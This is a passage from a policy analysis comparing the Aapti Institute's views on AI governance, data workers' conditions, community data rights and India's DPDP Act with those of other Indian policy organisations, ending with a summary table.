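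The guidelines also provide for an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute, according to PIB, the government's press office. By July 2026 the government had formed an AI Governance and Economic Group, which appears to replace the AI Governance Group. Two Aapti researchers, Ritvik Gupta and Nighat, mention the new group in *India Wants to Lead the AI Race*, published in The Wire, which is the most direct comment on the guidelines by Aapti staff. They object to the second principle, which puts people first, because they read "people" as including those who use or oversee AI but not the workers who prepare its data.

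### Access and power at the February 2026 summit

Kapoor made a related complaint about the India AI Impact Summit, which MeitY organised in New Delhi in February 2026. One of its working groups was called "Democratising AI Resources". In the Deccan Herald, Kapoor and Tim Davies of the British group Connected by Data welcomed the word "democratising" but thought the organisers risked reducing it to access, meaning more users and more markets. They argued that democracy is the power to decide how to distribute resources, and that "participation without power is performance". The IndiaAI Mission's cheap processors would count as access in this sense, though Kapoor and Davies do not discuss them.

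Aapti's writing on AI includes a proposal to extend India's social audits to AI systems. In a social audit, residents compare official records with what they actually received, usually at a public meeting. The food security law already provides for such audits of ration shops. Suppose a state used an AI model to find fraudulent ration cards and cancelled forty in one hamlet. Each family alone might assume a clerical error, but people who heard all forty names at a meeting would suspect the model. This seems the most practical of Aapti's ideas on AI, because social audits are already established in law and in practice. But it gives residents less power than Kapoor and Davies ask for, since the audit takes place after the families have lost their grain and residents have no say in whether the state uses the model.

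The programme from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (2026) lists an Aapti session on data-sharing infrastructure for AI at the summit's main venue, and joint sessions elsewhere in the city on the future of work and on the collective governance of AI. Kapoor and Davies also co-chaired a symposium on participatory AI the week of the summit.

A month earlier, Kapoor had co-written a sceptical essay about the event, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), published on the website of the AI Now Institute, a US research group. It argues that the series of summits had drifted from its original concern with safety, and describes the official themes as perhaps deliberately broad but apparently unfocused. The essay belongs to a collection that Aapti helped produce. Other contributors, whose opinions are their own, include Nikhil Dey on accountability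 and Joan Kinyua on human capital (AI Now Institute, *Introducing the Series*). Kapoor is blunter in the essay than in her Think20 briefs, which suggests those briefs were partly diplomatic.

### The workers who prepare the data

Data workers label images, transcribe speech, check what models produce and remove violent material from social media. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which Aapti wrote for the German development agency GIZ, examines their work in Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia, drawing on interviews, consultations and earlier research. Some moderators have only seconds for each item and must be right 98 or 99 per cent of the time. Those who miss their targets can lose bonuses that make up 50 to 70 per cent of their pay. Non-disclosure agreements deter them from telling anyone about these conditions.

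Most of the detailed cases come from Kenya and the Philippines, so they do not show how common such conditions are in India. On South Asia, the experts Aapti consulted were more concerned with data workers' legal status. Platforms classify these workers as independent contractors, so minimum-wage and social security law does not cover them. Aapti found little policy debate about this in India. Gupta and Nighat therefore want the government to start by finding out how many data workers there are, where they live and which companies they ultimately work for.

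The recommendations to governments include written contracts, limits on exposure to disturbing material, hazard pay and a right to organise. Aapti complains that data workers have no share in the ownership or profits of what they help to make, but its remedies come from labour law. A data steward would let the workers bargain over the use of the data as well as their pay, but Aapti does not develop that idea here.

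Gupta and Nighat argue that AI policy should address the conditions of data workers because state laws on platform work, such as Karnataka's, fit data work badly. Much of the work takes place in outsourcing firms rather than on apps, and the company that wants the data is often abroad. Their point about platform law is fair, but voluntary guidelines could not make anyone pay a minimum wage either. The government has more leverage as a funder. The guidelines propose a network of AI Data Labs to teach people to annotate and curate data, and MeitY could require firms that recruit from the labs to offer decent terms. Aapti's report for GIZ also recommends labour clauses in government AI contracts, covering living wages, disclosure of subcontractors' names and independent audits.

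Better terms will not help workers whose jobs disappear. Natarajan, Barua and colleagues (2025), all from Aapti, point out that generative AI cannot deliver food but can do many of the jobs that freelancers find online. Some people now do both in-person and online work. In September 2025 Uber began a pilot in 12 Indian cities in which drivers label data through its app, so drivers who might want a say over their trip records may also be training AI systems between trips.

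Gupta and Nighat want expert bodies on AI policy to include data workers as well as businesses, but it is not obvious who would represent the workers. Kapoor asked the 2020 committee the same question about communities. App-based workers in Telangana have had a union since 2021, but Aapti's report for GIZ describes organising among gig workers in South Asia as still at an early stage. Data workers are harder to organise because they are scattered across short contracts and layers of subcontractors.

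## How Aapti's views compare with those of other Indian policy organisations

Like data workers, other groups would struggle to find a representative. When the Gopalakrishnan committee invited comments in 2020 on its plan for community rights over non-personal data, several Indian policy organisations asked who could speak for a neighbourhood, or for everyone with diabetes. They disagreed about whether communities should have such rights.

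### Should communities hold rights over data?

IT for Change, a non-profit that works on technology and society, defended the plan. Its executive director, Parminder Jeet Singh, had helped write it as one of the committee's eight members. The president of NASSCOM, the software industry's association, was also a member, according to *Member Consultation*, a summary of the proposals by the industry body DSCI.

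IT for Change's *Treating Data as Commons* compares data to roads and electricity, which governments often owned or closely regulated so that every business could use them. If companies had to share the data they gather from society, they would compete on the quality of their services instead of on exclusive access to data. The article calls this community ownership, by which it means returning data to everyone in society who needs it. Under this scheme, a start-up could probably obtain ride-hailing drivers' trip records even if most of the drivers objected. Kapoor, by contrast, wanted the group itself to set the terms.

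Burman (2020), in *Regulations Proposed by Draft Report on Non-Personal Data Need a Relook*, argues that the committee's plan for non-personal data would overturn India's intellectual property regime, and that companies will invest less in data if the state can make them hand it over. He thinks the committee never explained why competition law could not deal with data monopolies. He also expects that rules which apply only above a certain volume of data would encourage firms to stay small, as similar thresholds did in Indian manufacturing. Burman was then a fellow at Carnegie India, a think tank that takes no institutional positions, so these views are his own.

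Burman's point about investment is stronger than his point about property, because the legal doubt about whether data can be property weakens a company's claim as much as a community's. Whether compulsory sharing would discourage investment depends on the data. A firm that surveys every street in a city at its own expense might stop if rivals could have the maps for free, but a ride-hailing company must record trips in order to charge for them. The effect would also depend on whether companies were compensated, and summaries of the committee's first report differ on this. PRS India says companies would have supplied raw data for free, while DSCI says they would have been compensated even for data shared in the public interest. Burman objects to compulsory sharing, but drivers who pool copies of their own records take nothing from the company, so his argument is a much weaker objection to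 data stewardship than to IT for Change's commons.

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal think tank, comes closest to Kapoor's position. Its *Data Stewardship for Non-Personal Data in India* recommends data trusts to widen access to data and protect the privacy of groups. Vidhi rejects data exchanges because they give the community too little part in managing the data, and it thinks cooperatives would meet only some of the need. Trusts have an advantage because they can involve people who are not members and supply no data, so a trust for trip records could involve passengers. In Vidhi's model, sub-committees of data providers, data users and community members help a board of trustees make policy. Community members could enforce the trustees' duties, and an independent public body would register and supervise each trust.

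This answers much of what Kapoor's article left open, but Vidhi also found that no existing Indian legal form was suitable. Besides the familiar doubt about trusts, it found that a non-profit company, the form that Rathi and Upadhyay suggest, does not create enforceable duties owed directly to the public, so that version of Kapoor's trust is weaker than it first appears. Vidhi wants the state to learn from pilots first and then recognise data trusts as a new kind of legal entity. The Delhi transport project that Vidhi helped to organise relies on contracts, so it cannot show whether a community could hold trustees to their duties.

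Nigam's *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data* gives a good reply to a common objection to community rights, that nobody can say who the community is. Nigam was a research fellow at Vidhi but wrote in a personal capacity. He concedes that the committee gave the phrase "community data rights" little substance, but he would keep it as a claim about distributive justice. For example, buyers and sellers in India generate Amazon's sales data but have no say in how the company uses it. He cites work by Elinor Ostrom and Sheila Foster on commons to show that communities can govern shared resources fairly. However, Ostrom found that lasting commons usually had clear boundaries, so her work supports rights for a fishing village better than for everyone who shops online.

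The Internet Democracy Project, a feminist research group, rejected the committee's starting point that data is an economic resource. In *Reclaiming the person in non-personal data*, the group's submission of 13 September 2020, Kovacs and Jain argue that data about people remains tied to their bodies. When COVID-19 patients had to install a quarantine app, for instance, their location data was valuable to the government because it kept them in one place.

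Kovacs and Jain see some use for trustees in communities that are already marginalised, such as indigenous peoples, if members choose and run the trustee. As evidence that this can work, they cite India's elected village councils, which have given women and disadvantaged castes more say in local development. But they see little value in a trustee for people whom software has sorted into a category they have never heard of. For them, the submission recommends transparency, audits of algorithms and a regulator with the power to punish.

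People cannot appoint anyone to represent a group they do not know they belong to, which is a serious difficulty for Aapti. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software picks out the drivers who will accept low fares. These drivers do not know that they form a group. A steward for all the city's drivers might discover the pattern by comparing its members' pay, but only if enough drivers had joined. An auditor with access to the software could find it much more easily.

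Researchers at the Centre for Internet & Society welcomed the committee's interest in collective privacy but criticised its choice of trustees. The health ministry would have been the trustee for data on diabetes across India, which assumed that all patients wanted the same thing. The researchers recommended that communities appoint their own trustees through a clear and representative process, and that any individual be able to complain about a trustee's conduct. They also pointed out that a government body could request data and then act as its trustee. Kapoor raised a similar concern at the end of her article in The Hindu, warning that the new structures might be open to regulatory capture.

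### Does the DPDP Act protect people adequately?

Burman was much happier with the data protection bill that the government published in November 2022. Its 2019 predecessor would have created a powerful Data Protection Authority to write detailed rules and supervise the whole economy. The new draft proposed only a Board to investigate breaches and impose penalties. In *Resisting the Leviathan*, Burman (2022) argues that India had no experience of regulating data, whereas Europe had almost three decades of privacy law before it adopted its current regulation. He thought an inexperienced authority would have made mistakes that hurt small firms most, while the Board could develop standards one case at a time. His main criticism was of the exemptions for government agencies.

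Vidhi regards the Board's narrow powers as a weakness. In *Comments on the Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, Chaudhuri, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out that neither the Act nor the draft Rules define anonymisation, and that the Board has no power to set a standard for it. A company could remove the names from its records, call the records anonymous and stop complying with the Act, even if someone could still easily identify the people in them. They also question the Board's independence, because it may have to hear complaints against the government, yet the government has much influence over the choice of its members and the Board has no fund of its own. Vidhi also objects that public bodies may process data without consent on the basis of a policy alone, even though the Supreme Court held in the Puttaswamy case that any state action restricting privacy requires a law.

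Burman would presumably answer that the Board's decisions will fill such gaps, but he accepts that this depends on its independence and expertise. Vidhi's argument is stronger so far, because four years after Burman wrote, the Board has yet to decide a case, and companies have had neither a regulator's standards nor past decisions to follow.

Even a strong and independent Board would still be enforcing the rights of individuals. In *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy*, Sukriti and Srivastava (2026) of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi make the same criticism of consent as Kapoor. Their clearest example is a system that Delhi Police use to predict where crime will occur. It mapped emergency calls and crime data that reflected old prejudices, which led to heavier policing of marginalised communities. The system could do this without any personal data, so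 no resident could have prevented it by refusing consent.

One of their remedies is a "right to reasonable inferences", proposed by the scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. Before processing any data, an organisation would have to explain why the data is a valid basis for the inference, why the inference is appropriate for the decision, and whether the method is reliable. Nobody would have to prove harm first. This would help people who do not know how software has grouped them, but someone must be able to read the explanations and challenge bad ones. The DPDP Act has no provision for collective redress, according to the Chambers legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), although a civil court can permit one person to sue on behalf of others with the same interest. A data steward could organise such a suit, so this right would make Aapti's intermediaries more useful.

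Other critics think the Act has the wrong foundation. IT for Change complained in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill* (2022) that the bill reduced data protection to a contractual obligation and abandoned its basis in the right to privacy. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected to the processing of personal data without consent, according to IAPP's *Government receives more than 20K submissions on India's proposed DPDPB*. The journalist Geeta Seshu and the Software Freedom Law Centre have since challenged parts of the Act in the Supreme Court, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

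The Act may also obstruct Aapti's proposal to extend social audits to AI. *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, warns that the Act weakened India's freedom of information law by banning the disclosure of "personal information". Social audits depend on disclosure, because residents need to know whose ration cards a model has cancelled. An official might now refuse to release the names on privacy grounds.

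### Does AI need binding rules?

*India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a Carnegie India paper (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), found that few people in Indian AI policy wanted a general AI law, at least for the time being. It drew on 17 interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and on many other discussions. Opponents of binding rules argued that nobody had assessed the risks comprehensively or shown a market failure, that existing laws covered many of the harms, and that self-regulation would cost less. Mohanty and Sahu largely accept these arguments, but they would consider some new rights, such as compensation for the misuse of AI and a right to object to automated decisions. Their interviews took place before MeitY had even published its draft report on AI governance, so they are a poor guide to opinion in December 2026.

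The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation use the example of hiring to show another flaw in the demand for evidence. MeitY's guidelines list four existing laws that apply when recruitment software discriminates, the same four as in Mohanty and Sahu's paper. To use them, a rejected applicant would have to learn that software had screened her, gather proof that it discriminated, and persuade a court that either the employer or the developer was responsible. No law makes companies disclose what she needs to know. Few such cases will reach court, and a government waiting for evidence of harm could take the small number as a sign that voluntary measures work.

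The two organisations are at least as worried about the state, because the guidelines recommend no independent oversight of AI in policing or welfare. Maharashtra's chief minister announced a tool that would analyse people's speech to help police find illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. He put its accuracy at 60 per cent, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), and linguists doubt that it can work, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali. Data stewardship offers little protection in a case like this, because a steward bargains by withholding data, and a labourer whom the police stop in the street can hardly refuse to speak.

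IT for Change wants the most extensive rules. In its 2025 submission on the draft guidelines, it asked for mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents, regular impact evaluations and a public repository of algorithms. It also wanted communities to receive a fair share of the value that AI creates from public datasets, which would fit Aapti's work on stewards. Its researchers Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami went further in a February 2026 interview with Kalia, *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*. They called for a general law to apply fundamental rights to AI, with separate laws for particular sectors and new bodies to enforce them.

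The Centre for Internet & Society was more cautious in its 2025 comments. It wanted the government to map existing central and state laws and find out whether regulators could enforce them. It criticised the plan for a database of AI incidents, which would record harm only after it had happened, and preferred to assess risks before anyone deployed a system. It also recommended audits. These seem feasible, since 77 per cent of the healthcare institutions and 64 per cent of the technology companies in its survey on AI in healthcare already checked their privacy and security measures, though an audit for bias would be harder.

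Some of the best evidence against binding rules comes from India's existing rules on AI-generated media. These took effect on 20 February 2026, according to IAPP, and require platforms to label realistic AI-generated media and remove unlawful items within three hours of a court or government order. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate expects platforms to delete too much to meet the deadline. It notes that the rules do not explicitly exempt satire or journalism, and that the authorities can obtain a user's identity without a judge's approval. A government can clearly use binding rules against its critics, which is a strong reason to be careful about powers to remove speech. However, a duty to tell job applicants that software has screened them would give officials no comparable power.

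### What is distinctive about Aapti

Most of Aapti's criticisms are common in Indian civil society. The Centre for Communication Governance's staff share its doubts about individual consent, and the Internet Democracy Project and the Centre for Internet & Society also ask who would represent a community. Aapti's approach to solutions is more unusual. The other organisations mostly focus on what the state should do, such as pass a law, strengthen a regulator or, in Burman's case, hold back. Aapti asks what sort of organisation could bargain for a group, who would pay for it and whether people would join. Vidhi has worked out the legal structure in more detail, but Aapti has done more to find out whether stewards would work in practice, and it reported that a data trust would not work for smallholder farmers.

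The cost of this approach is that Aapti has published little on particular laws. An official who wanted to amend the DPDP Rules could take wording straight from Vidhi's submission, whereas Kapoor's articles would give her only a general direction. On the three questions, the organisations divide as follows:

| Question | Aapti | Largely yes | No, or only on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should communities hold rights over data? | Kapoor, 2020: yes, through trustees with a fiduciary duty | IT for Change; Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy | Burman, 2020: no. Kovacs and Jain, 2020: for marginalised communities that choose their own trustees. Centre for Internet & Society, 2020: only with representative trustees |
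| Does the DPDP Act protect people adequately? | No published position found | Burman, 2022, on the draft bill, except for government exemptions | IT for Change, 2022, on the draft bill; Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025; Sukriti and Srivastava, 2026 |
| Does AI need binding rules? | No published position found on a general AI law; its GIZ report recommends labour protections for data workers | IT for Change, 2025; Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation, 2026 | Mohanty and Sahu, 2024: only where evidence shows a need. Centre for Internet & Society, 2025: map existing law first, and add audits |
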